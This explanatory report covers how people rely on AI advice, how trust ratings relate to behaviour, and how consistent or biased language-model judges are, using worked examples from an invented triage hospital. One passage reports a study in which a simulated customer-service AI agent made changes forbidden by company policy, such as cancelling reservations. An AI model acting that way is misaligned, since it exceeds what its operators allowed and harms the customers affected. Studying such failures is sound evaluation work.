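Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use a procedure that records each person's decision before and after the advice:

1. The person looks at the case and decides alone.
2. The tool gives its advice.
3. The person decides again, and can keep or change the first answer.

They then consider only the cases in which either the person or the tool was right at first, but not both. If the person and the tool agreed from the start, nobody can tell from the final decision which of them the person relied on.

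Suppose the triage nurses follow this procedure to decide whether each of the invented hospital's 1,000 patients is urgent. They disagree with the tool about 100 patients. The tool is right about 60 of them, and the nurses are right about the other 40.

| Nurse's first decision | Tool's advice | Nurse's final decision | Patients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 54 | Correct reliance on the tool |
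| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 32 | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates from these outcomes. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of their own mistakes that people correct when the tool is right:

RAIR = correct reliance on the tool ÷ (correct reliance on the tool + under-reliance) = 54 ÷ 60 = 0.90

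Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of their own correct decisions that people keep when the tool is wrong:

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance) = 8 ÷ 40 = 0.20

When the nurses disagree with the tool, they adopt its answer 90% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the same procedure to advice from language models, divides the first rate by the second. Here the ratio is 1.125, close to the value of 1 that would mean the nurses couldn't tell good advice from bad.

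The simpler measures don't show whether the nurses should follow the tool. If the nurses never change their minds when they already agree with it, the agreement fraction is 98.6% and the switch fraction is 86%, which shows only that they usually follow it. The trust rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't settle the question either, because nurses on another ward could give the same rating and keep 32 of the 40 correct decisions instead of eight.

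### How much reliance is appropriate?

Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach the ideal RAIR and RSR of 1 in practice. They instead call reliance appropriate if the person and the tool together do better than either alone. If people keep their decisions whenever the tool agrees with them, the pair does better than the tool alone when the cases where people keep a correct decision against wrong advice outnumber those where they reject correct advice.

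The nurses pass this test. The tool alone is correct for 890 patients and the nurses alone would be correct for 870, including 830 for whom both are right from the start. With the tool, the nurses are correct for 892. That is two more than the tool alone, because they keep eight correct decisions that the tool contradicts and reject six correct pieces of advice. By this definition, the nurses are relying on the tool appropriately, even though they abandon 80% of their correct decisions when it contradicts them.

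The reason is that if a tool's mistakes follow no pattern people can recognise, their best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the tool or their own judgement. For the nurses, that is the tool. A low RSR may mean that the nurses are too deferential, or that they cannot tell which flags are wrong. Their colleagues who kept 32 of the 40 would have got 916 patients right, so there is a lot to gain if the mistakes are recognisable.

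Under this definition, every decision also counts equally, regardless of the harm a mistake would cause. Suppose the six rejected pieces of advice were about urgent patients, whom the nurses then left waiting, and each of the eight decisions they kept avoided a false alarm. If missing an urgent patient is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital would have done better to follow the tool every time.

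Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measures on 199 online participants, who had to identify fake hotel reviews. They earned a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each correct answer. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | RAIR | RSR | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 4.45 |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 4.40 |

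Highlighting the words made people better at accepting correct advice (p = 0.05) but did not significantly change RSR or trust. Measuring only trust would have missed this improvement. However, participants did not do significantly better with the AI than alone, so neither group relied on it appropriately by the study's definition.

Reporting RAIR and RSR separately matters because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Researchers who reported only one measure would have reached opposite conclusions about using examples, depending on which measure they chose.

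Combining everything into one percentage causes a similar problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores appropriate reliance by whether the final decision is correct. Adding explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. If advice is usually right, people can improve their score just by following it more often.

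Schemmer and colleagues note that the two-step procedure may lead people to cling to their first answer, which could partly explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Deciding alone first may reduce over-reliance too, so a nurse who sees the tool's flag before she sees the patient might rely on it more than she would in such an experiment. The researchers also chose the reviews so that the AI, normally 86% accurate, was wrong half the time.

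In ordinary work, there is often no decision to record before the tool gives its advice. The clinicians in the Kenyan trial received recommendations while they were still typing up the consultation. The trial's figures show how often they followed the advice, but not how often it changed their minds.

### The 2026 review

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Of 729 search results, 22 met their criteria. They left out studies that measured only things like agreement, switching or overall accuracy, so the 22 probably represent the more careful part of the field. Even these studies follow three different views of what appropriate reliance is:

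- The traditional view looks at whether the person's final decision was right and whether the AI's advice was.
- The appropriateness view is that of Schemmer and colleagues, and considers only cases of initial disagreement in which one side was right.
- The dominance view asks whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms their decisions.

The 70 patients about whom both the nurses and the tool were wrong show how much the choice matters.

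| View | Studies | Nurse wrong, tool wrong, final decision wrong (70 patients) | Nurse wrong, tool right, final decision right (54 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 10 | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Appropriateness | 10 | Not counted | Correct AI reliance |
| Dominance | 2 | Detrimental reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

On the traditional view, the nurses over-relied on the tool in 102 of the 110 cases where it was wrong, or 93%. On the appropriateness view, they did so in 32 of 40, or 80%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same 32 by all 100 disagreements, giving 32%. A hospital comparing published over-reliance rates would need to check that they use the same denominator before concluding that one group of users over-relied more than another.

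The appropriateness view is better for judging the nurses' ability to recognise bad advice, because the tool can't have misled them about patients they had already got wrong. But the tool also failed to correct those 70 mistakes, and some of the patients may have come to harm, so an evaluation of risk has to include these cases.

The evidence has other gaps. Seven of the 22 studies used simulated AI. Most used tasks with a known correct answer, but there is often no such answer to check a language model's advice against. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, notes that appropriate reliance is hard to define and score for such questions. It instead measures how confident people are in deciding when to rely on the model, though that confidence may be misplaced.

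The most serious gap for a hospital is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports RAIR and RSR for diagnoses of colds, influenza and dengue, but it deliberately recruited lay people. Triage nurses may be better at noticing bad advice because they have training and can examine the patient, though they may have less time to look for it when other patients are waiting.

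## Do people trust better tools more, and act on that trust?

A hospital that uses trust ratings to evaluate its triage tool assumes that nurses give a better tool a higher rating, and that nurses who give a higher rating follow the tool more. Experiments support the first assumption when people find out which advice was wrong. The evidence that people act on their ratings is much weaker.

### When people see the mistakes

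Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people a memory test with an automated aid. The participants looked at 150 pictures and later had to recognise one of them in each of 40 pairs. For each pair they chose alone, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Depending on the group, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the participants knew only that it was imperfect. (Automation researchers usually call this share "reliability", although it is a measure of accuracy.)

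| Aid's accuracy | Average trust after the 40th pair | Average score on the Jian questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 |

Accuracy predicted both measures after the researchers allowed for how readily each person trusted machines in general. The coefficient was 1.32 for the rating after the 40th pair and 0.77 for the questionnaire (both p < 0.001). These coefficients match the slopes in the table and are not correlations, so one more percentage point of accuracy went with about 1.3 more points of trust on the rating scale, or 0.77 on the questionnaire.

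A wrong recommendation reduced trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while a right one raised it by only 1.2 to 1.9. Trust also depended on the outcome, even when the aid performed equally badly. When people had chosen correctly at first and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and 3.7 if they ignored it.

Individual ratings varied a lot. In the 70% group, the standard deviation was 25.7 points, larger than the difference between the average ratings for the best and worst aids. One person's rating would therefore be a poor guide to which aid they had used.

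### When people can't check the answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested whether the public can tell good medical answers from bad ones. The researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as highly accurate and 44% as low in accuracy.

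The study recruited 300 people for three experiments. In one of them, 96 participants rated a mixture of answers without knowing who or what had written them:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Tendency to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

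Participants trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and only 0.20 points less than the high-accuracy AI answers. In another experiment, participants correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer about half the time.

The comparison with doctors is less worrying than it seems, because six other physicians who judged the doctors' and the AI's answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. The "low accuracy" category also includes doubtful answers, since an answer could be put there if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The small difference between the two kinds of AI answer is more worrying, but the participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and nobody had to act on the advice.

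Feedback probably explains much of the contrast with the memory test. Yang's participants could work out after every pair whether the aid had been right, whereas Shekar's participants never found out. A triage nurse gets only some feedback. She may discover a false alarm within minutes, when she examines the patient, but never hear about a patient who went home and deteriorated. Her trust may therefore reflect the tool's false alarm rate better than its sensitivity. In the invented hospital, where the false alarm rate is the same in both groups, the nurses could easily fail to notice that the tool misses more urgent patients in group B.

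### Persuasive explanations

An explanation could help people without medical training spot bad advice, or it could persuade them to follow it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether skin lesions in photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's help. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its verdict and confidence, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

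| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap of the relevant areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong. They still produced the largest overall improvement, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, these explanations would help more than the verdict alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But that calculation counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm, and most of the participants' improvement with AI came from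 recognising harmless moles.

The table shows what people answered, so it is evidence about reliance, although Xu and colleagues describe these results as misplaced trust. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not its advice was correct.

### Do professionals resist bad advice?

The same study tested 153 primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. It describes the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

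But the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease themselves, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Better evidence for the value of experience is that 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, especially if it came with a language model's explanation.

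Other studies have found that faulty AI advice makes professionals much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced radiologists it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a larger, randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations didn't significantly reduce this loss.

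*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. It tested whether physicians with AI training would resist bad advice when they could choose whether to use the tool. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases.

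The newsletter AI-Rx gives average scores of 73.3% for the group with flawed advice and 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. It also reports a 14-point reduction, which is larger than the 11.6-point difference between these averages and may be an adjusted figure. For the physicians' top choice of diagnosis, the gap between the groups was 18.3 points. The flawed advice lowered scores even though the physicians had training and were free to ignore it.

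Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Part of the gap may come from the good advice helping the group that received it. Xu and colleagues compared physicians' answers with the same physicians' unaided answers, which is another reason their physicians look more resistant.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored significantly higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The traffic-light signal may have mattered more than the benchmark figure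 because it could help them identify which cases to doubt, but the trial tested the two together.

### Do people who trust a tool more rely on it more?

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and "dependence", their word for using automation or following its advice. They found a low average correlation between the two across people. The individual figures are in an earlier version of the review, in Patton's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023).

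The thesis lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, and reports a mean of 0.15. At that mean, differences in trust would account for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both were normally distributed, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people would also be the more reliant one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results vary widely between studies. Chien and colleagues found correlations from 0.09 to 0.44 in groups of 120 to 360 people, Pharmer and colleagues found 0.45 among 72 people, and Huegli and colleagues found correlations between −0.22 and 0.20. Several of the 25 correlations come from the same participants, so they are not all independent. The average may also be slightly too high, because one paper reported a significant correlation of 0.31 but gave no figure for another that was not significant.

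Noisy measurement could make the relationship look weaker than it is. By Spearman's formula, if the measures of trust and reliance each had a reliability of only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true one of 0.30. Even a correlation of 0.30 would leave more than 90% of the variation in reliance unexplained.

Trust may affect how closely people check a tool more than whether they follow it. In three correlations based on eye movements, people who trusted automation more looked at it less (average correlation −0.31), though one of the three came from only six people. This could matter to a hospital as much as agreement with the tool, since a nurse who no longer checks the screen can't catch the tool's mistakes.

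*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, looked for the same relationship among 17 military aviators. They managed four simulated flight tasks at once, and could switch on automation for any task themselves or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. After each five-minute trial, they completed the Jian trust questionnaire. Neither their scores nor their general tendency to trust technology significantly predicted how much they used the automation. They also used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, although using it improved their performance.

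With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The Army study is therefore evidence against a strong relationship, but it could easily have missed one as weak as Patton's average.

### Does reliance fall when trust does?

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) concludes that when people report less trust, their reliance doesn't consistently fall by a similar amount. This is plausible, but the review covers only six studies, and only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that experiment, reliance fell less than trust did. In another of the six, telling people that the stakes were high affected their stated trust more than their reliance.

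Patton and Wickens found a similar pattern in experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. The factor of two depends on how researchers put a rating and a behaviour on the same scale, so it is less informative than the finding that trust rose faster. A developer who improved a tool and measured only trust would probably overestimate how much users' behaviour had changed.

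By contrast, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Wharton School paper in which people with high trust in AI were more likely to adopt its answers uncritically. A low average correlation doesn't rule this out, because trust could matter a good deal when someone is answering questions alone with a chatbot and much less when a pilot is handling four tasks at once.

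### Why some studies find a strong relationship

The highest correlation in Patton's table, 0.71, comes from a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray with six people. A sample that small can easily show a strong correlation by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, and the same experiment also produced a correlation of −0.16.

Sample size isn't the only explanation. Patton's correlations compare different people with one another, but trust could still guide each person's behaviour over time. Suppose the invented hospital improves its tool and asks three nurses about it before and after:

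| | Trust before | Flags followed before | Trust after | Flags followed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 3 | 70% | 4 | 80% |
| Nurse 2 | 4 | 50% | 5 | 60% |
| Nurse 3 | 5 | 70% | 6 | 80% |

Each nurse follows more flags once she trusts the tool more, but across nurses the correlation between trust and following flags is exactly zero, both before and after the improvement. Studies in which trust and reliance rise together after a change in the tool's performance are therefore compatible with Patton's low average correlation. The rise doesn't prove that trust caused the nurses to follow more flags, because they may have noticed that the flags were better.

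Self-confidence also affects reliance. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise did the task by hand. In Patton's experiments, which included a simulated warehouse and a task of spotting hostile ships, the difference between trust and self-confidence was related to how much people used the automation. Two nurses who both rate their trust in a tool at 5 could therefore behave quite differently if one rates her own judgement at 6 and the other at 3, and an evaluator who asked only about trust would miss that difference.

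Heavy workloads can make people rely on a tool they don't particularly trust. The Army pilots were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when they felt busier. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) also notes that people may rely on a system to save time. The effect of workload on trust itself is less clear. Of three experiments in Patton's review, one found more trust under a heavier load, one found less and one found no difference.

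People also need to be able to refuse a tool's advice for their trust to affect whether they follow it. The thesis cites Hoff and Bashir's theory that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide, or can't judge how much the automation is helping them. Nurses required by hospital policy to escalate every flag would do so whatever they thought of the tool. Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics could ignore the model's advice, so their trust had more chance to affect what they did.

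### What an evaluator can do with a trust rating

A trust rating is reasonable evidence of how users feel about a tool, and changes in it can be a useful warning. If the nurses' average rating drops from 6 to 4 in the month after a software update, the hospital should find out what they have noticed.

To predict what an individual nurse will do, the hospital should use the log of her decisions, which would be far more informative than her trust rating. Suppose nurses follow 80% of flags on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the correlation between trust and following flags is 0.15, the best prediction for a nurse whose trust is one standard deviation above average is 81.5%.

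A high rating is even weaker evidence that the tool works well, particularly if the nurses never hear about its worst mistakes. Telling them each month which unflagged patients turned out to be urgent, with separate figures for groups A and B, would make their trust more likely to match the tool's performance.

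## Can a tool do well on one measure and badly on another?

The nurses could learn from monthly figures for each group where the hospital tool tends to fail, but not whether it would miss the same patients if they came back tomorrow. Two tools with the same accuracy and expected harm can still differ in where they tend to fail or in how consistently they treat the same case. A worked example shows that this is possible, and studies of language models have found it in practice.

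### Three tools with the same accuracy

Suppose the hospital can choose between three tools for its 1,000 patients:

- The original tool gives the same answers on every run. It finds 90% of urgent patients in group A and 65% in group B.
- The even tool also gives the same answers on every run, but it finds 80% of urgent patients in both groups.
- The random tool flags each urgent patient with a probability of 0.8 and each other patient with a probability of 0.1, and it draws afresh on every run.

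The original and even tools both wrongly flag 10% of the non-urgent patients in each group.

| | Original tool | Even tool | Random tool (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed in A (of 60) | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Urgent patients missed in B (of 40) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms (of 900) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Cost per patient if a miss costs 50 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
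| Gap in sensitivity (A − B) | 25 points | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 1 | 0.612 |

Each tool misses 20 urgent patients and raises 90 false alarms, so all three have the same accuracy and expected cost. Outcome consistency is 1 for the original and even tools, because they are either always right or always wrong about any given patient. For the random tool, over many runs, the calculation is:

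1. The tool is right about an urgent patient in 80% of runs, which gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.
2. It is right about a non-urgent patient in 90% of runs, which gives (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.
3. The average over all patients is (100 × 0.36 + 900 × 0.64) ÷ 1,000 = 0.612.

If the random tool were run twice, about 194 of the 1,000 patients would get opposite answers. The number of missed patients would also vary, mostly between 12 and 28, so the cost of a single run could easily be 0.70 or 1.48.

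Because the random tool is inconsistent, running it repeatedly can reduce its errors. If the hospital ran it five times for each patient and took the majority answer, it would miss about 6 urgent patients and raise about 8 false alarms, and the cost would fall to 0.30. The other two tools would stay at 1.09 however often the hospital ran them. Real tools rarely make such independent errors from one run to the next, though. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked language models to judge the same answers several times and took a majority vote. The errors of repeated votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another, so voting helped very little.

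Risk can vary while consistency and the group gap stay the same. The earlier tool with 90 misses and 20 false alarms has a risk of 4.52, even if it is perfectly consistent and misses the same share of urgent patients in both groups.

Trust can also vary separately from the other measures. Nurses who had seen only a demonstration might rate all three tools at 5 out of 7. After a few months, they might well trust the random tool less if they had entered the same patient twice and seen the flag disappear. Nothing similar would alert them to how the original tool treats group B.

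### Repeatable verdicts that depend on the order

Developers often use language models as judges to decide which of two answers to a question is better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 such judges for *Reliability without Validity*, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. They used three protocols:

- To measure agreement, they compared one verdict per pair of answers with the benchmark's label.
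- To measure consistency, they repeated each judgment three to five times, with the answers in both orders.
- To measure bias, they checked whether a judge favoured an answer because of its position or its length.

A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. One that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly repeatable, because it gives the same verdict on every run. But if someone swaps the answers, it picks the other one. If the better answer comes first half the time, the judge is right half the time. It could have looked perfect on one of the three benchmarks, because the standard software for running that benchmark puts every correct answer first. Norman and his co-authors randomised the order to prevent this.

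No real judge was that extreme, but two combined test-retest reliability above 0.95 with strong position bias. These are results from MT-Bench, a benchmark of 2,391 comparisons with human experts' verdicts:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Verdicts that changed when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
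| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

Qwen was the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most position-biased. MiniMax changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen when the order changed, but those changes didn't strongly favour either position. MiniMax was also the least repeatable judge, so some of the changes were probably due to chance. Claude Opus did well on both measures.

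A judge's repeatability was a poor guide to its position bias. Across the 17 judges with figures for both, the correlation between test-retest reliability and position bias was about 0.50, so the more repeatable judges were, if anything, more biased. Without Qwen and Gemini Flash, the correlation was about 0.05.

The exact size of the position bias is uncertain. The paper defines it as how far the win rate of the answer shown first is from 50%. Without ties, a bias of 0.192 would require at least 38% of verdicts to change when the answers were swapped, twice the reported share. Ties may explain the discrepancy. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret and supports the same conclusion about Qwen.

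The study also shows how much a measure of agreement depends on its definition. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench. Its raw agreement with the human experts was 0.849, but its kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.511. Chance explains only part of the drop, because with three equally common labels (first answer, second answer or tie), a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure also leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, and the judges probably did worse on those.

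### Repeatable verdicts that are too lenient or too harsh

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a language model judge 2,160 simulated customer service conversations, in which an AI agent could change bookings and orders. The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. The judge read the conversation while the benchmark checked the final state of the database, so their disagreement doesn't prove the judge wrong.

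Human labels on 120 of the conversations are better evidence. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the company's policy did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation it should have left alone. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on the version. A stronger model passed six. When it also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. Eleven cases are too few for a precise miss rate, but a company that chose this judge for its 98.2% consistency would have missed nearly all of the forbidden changes.

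A judge can also be consistently too harsh. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) asked 12 language models to mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Most models gave a dependable score with one marking, and the rest needed two. But on average, Llama 3.3 marked the essays 30 points higher than the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points lower.

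The models' correlations with the human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure harshness, because subtracting 189 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. Averaging repeated scores doesn't correct harshness either, since it "sharpens a biased estimate", as Sunkavalli writes.

Harsh scoring does real damage when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against the human scores. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct its average harshness reduced that to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so the human markers may have made some of the remaining errors.

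Differences between groups can be just as repeatable. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran its analysis of an early-warning system with 20 different random seeds. In every run, the false alarm rate was 42.9% for people under 25 and 62.1% for people aged 25 to 35.

### Steady verdicts that miss real changes

A triage tool should give the same answer whether a nurse types "chest pain" or "pain in the chest". It should be able to change its answer if she adds that the pain is spreading to the patient's left arm. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure these two abilities separately:

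invariance = share of edits that keep the meaning after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of edits that change the meaning after which the verdict changes

(This is not the same quantity as the hospital tool's sensitivity.)

The researchers tested seven language models that judged whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits in the test changed only format, style or clause order. Others made the claim broader, for example by extending it from one river basin to all basins, or more confident, for example by deleting "may". Three people labelled every edit without knowing its purpose, and the researchers kept only the edits that most of them read as intended. That left 246 of 288 edits meant to change the meaning and 96 of 190 meant to preserve it.

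The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that its invariance was at least 0.90. Average invariance was then 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had an invariance of 0.979 and a sensitivity of 0.093, so it kept its verdict after more than 90% of the edits that should have changed it. Two other judges both had an invariance of 0.906, but their sensitivities were 0.447 and 0.245.

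Chen and colleagues also prove that neither invariance nor sensitivity limits the other. For any two values s and r between 0 and 1, they construct a judge that keeps its original verdict with probability s after an edit that preserves the meaning, and changes it with probability r after an edit that alters the meaning. This is possible because no edit belongs to both categories. For example, a judge that always returns the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

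The proof correctly shows that sensitivity and invariance can't be calculated from each other by definition, but it doesn't show that developers can improve one without affecting the other. The constructed judge needs information about which kind of edit produced the text, which a real judge doesn't have because it receives only the text. A real judge's two scores are connected through its cut-off, because a cut-off that makes the verdict change more easily tends to raise sensitivity and lower invariance.

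The measured gap may also be too large. If the annotators wrongly marked an edit as changing the meaning, a judge that correctly kept its verdict would lose points for sensitivity. The invariance score may be too high because only three kinds of harmless edit survived the annotators' checks, and the judges might have failed on others. Correcting either problem would bring the two averages closer, although a gap of 0.63 could shrink considerably without closing.

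### How the measures affect one another

Measures that can vary separately may still be strongly correlated. In Yang and colleagues' study of language-model judges, accuracy and the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers had a correlation of −0.957 across eight judges on one benchmark. More accurate judges changed far fewer verdicts, but MiniMax M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Someone who knew only a judge's accuracy could have made a good guess at how its order effect compared with the others, but would still have needed to test the size of the effect.

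The number of mistakes also limits how much error rates can differ between groups. If all 20 of the hospital tool's misses were in group B, sensitivity would be 100% in group A and 50% in group B. With only two misses, the gap could not exceed 5 percentage points.

#### Random error and group gaps

Random error makes gaps between groups harder to measure. The random tool treats groups A and B alike, but in about one run in 20, the gap in sensitivity would be 16 points or more in either direction. A hospital that ran it once could easily see bias where there was none. Averaging ten runs would reduce the typical error in the gap from about 8 points to 2.6.

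The same problem arises when developers train a model more than once. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech model with six random seeds and measured a gap between ethnic groups each time. The gap had a standard deviation of 0.108 across runs. The difference between two runs varies more than a single run does, so if two models were trained once each, their gaps would have to differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 0.108 = 0.30 before chance became an unlikely explanation. This threshold is very rough because it is based on only six runs.

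Random error can also make a real gap look smaller. If a fault reversed the original tool's answer for a random 10% of patients, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 82% in group A and from 65% to 62% in group B. The gap would shrink from 25 points to 20, although the tool would be worse for both groups.

Recording people in the wrong group has a similar effect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* warns that such errors usually shrink a measured difference if they are equally likely whatever the outcome. If the hospital recorded the wrong group for a random 10% of patients, the 25-point gap would appear to be about 20 points.

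Inconsistency can affect one group more than another. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept a model, its data and its threshold fixed and changed only the precision of the computer's arithmetic. A decision could change only if the person's score was close enough to the threshold, so a group with more people near the threshold was more exposed to these changes.

In practice, the arithmetic alone had a tiny effect. It changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one kind of graphics processor and 39 on another, partly for different people. It changed none of the fairness verdicts under the study's main tests. Running a bigger model in a compressed format caused larger changes. The compressed model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, enough to pass a test with a 5-point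 limit. Zhang and Chu don't conclude that the compressed model was fairer, because it failed the same test when it had to select as many people as the original. Both gaps were close enough to the limit for sampling error to matter.

Averages over a group can also hide inconsistent decisions about individuals. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that predictions for some cases vary so much between trained models that the decision is effectively arbitrary. Two such models could have the same selection rates in every group and still select different people.

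#### Group gaps, reliance and harm

If a tool is less sensitive for one group, that group faces a higher risk unless something else compensates. With the even tool, the harm per patient is 1.09 in both groups. With the original tool, it is 0.50 lower in group A and 0.75 higher in group B. The change per patient is larger in group B because the same total change in harm is spread over fewer patients.

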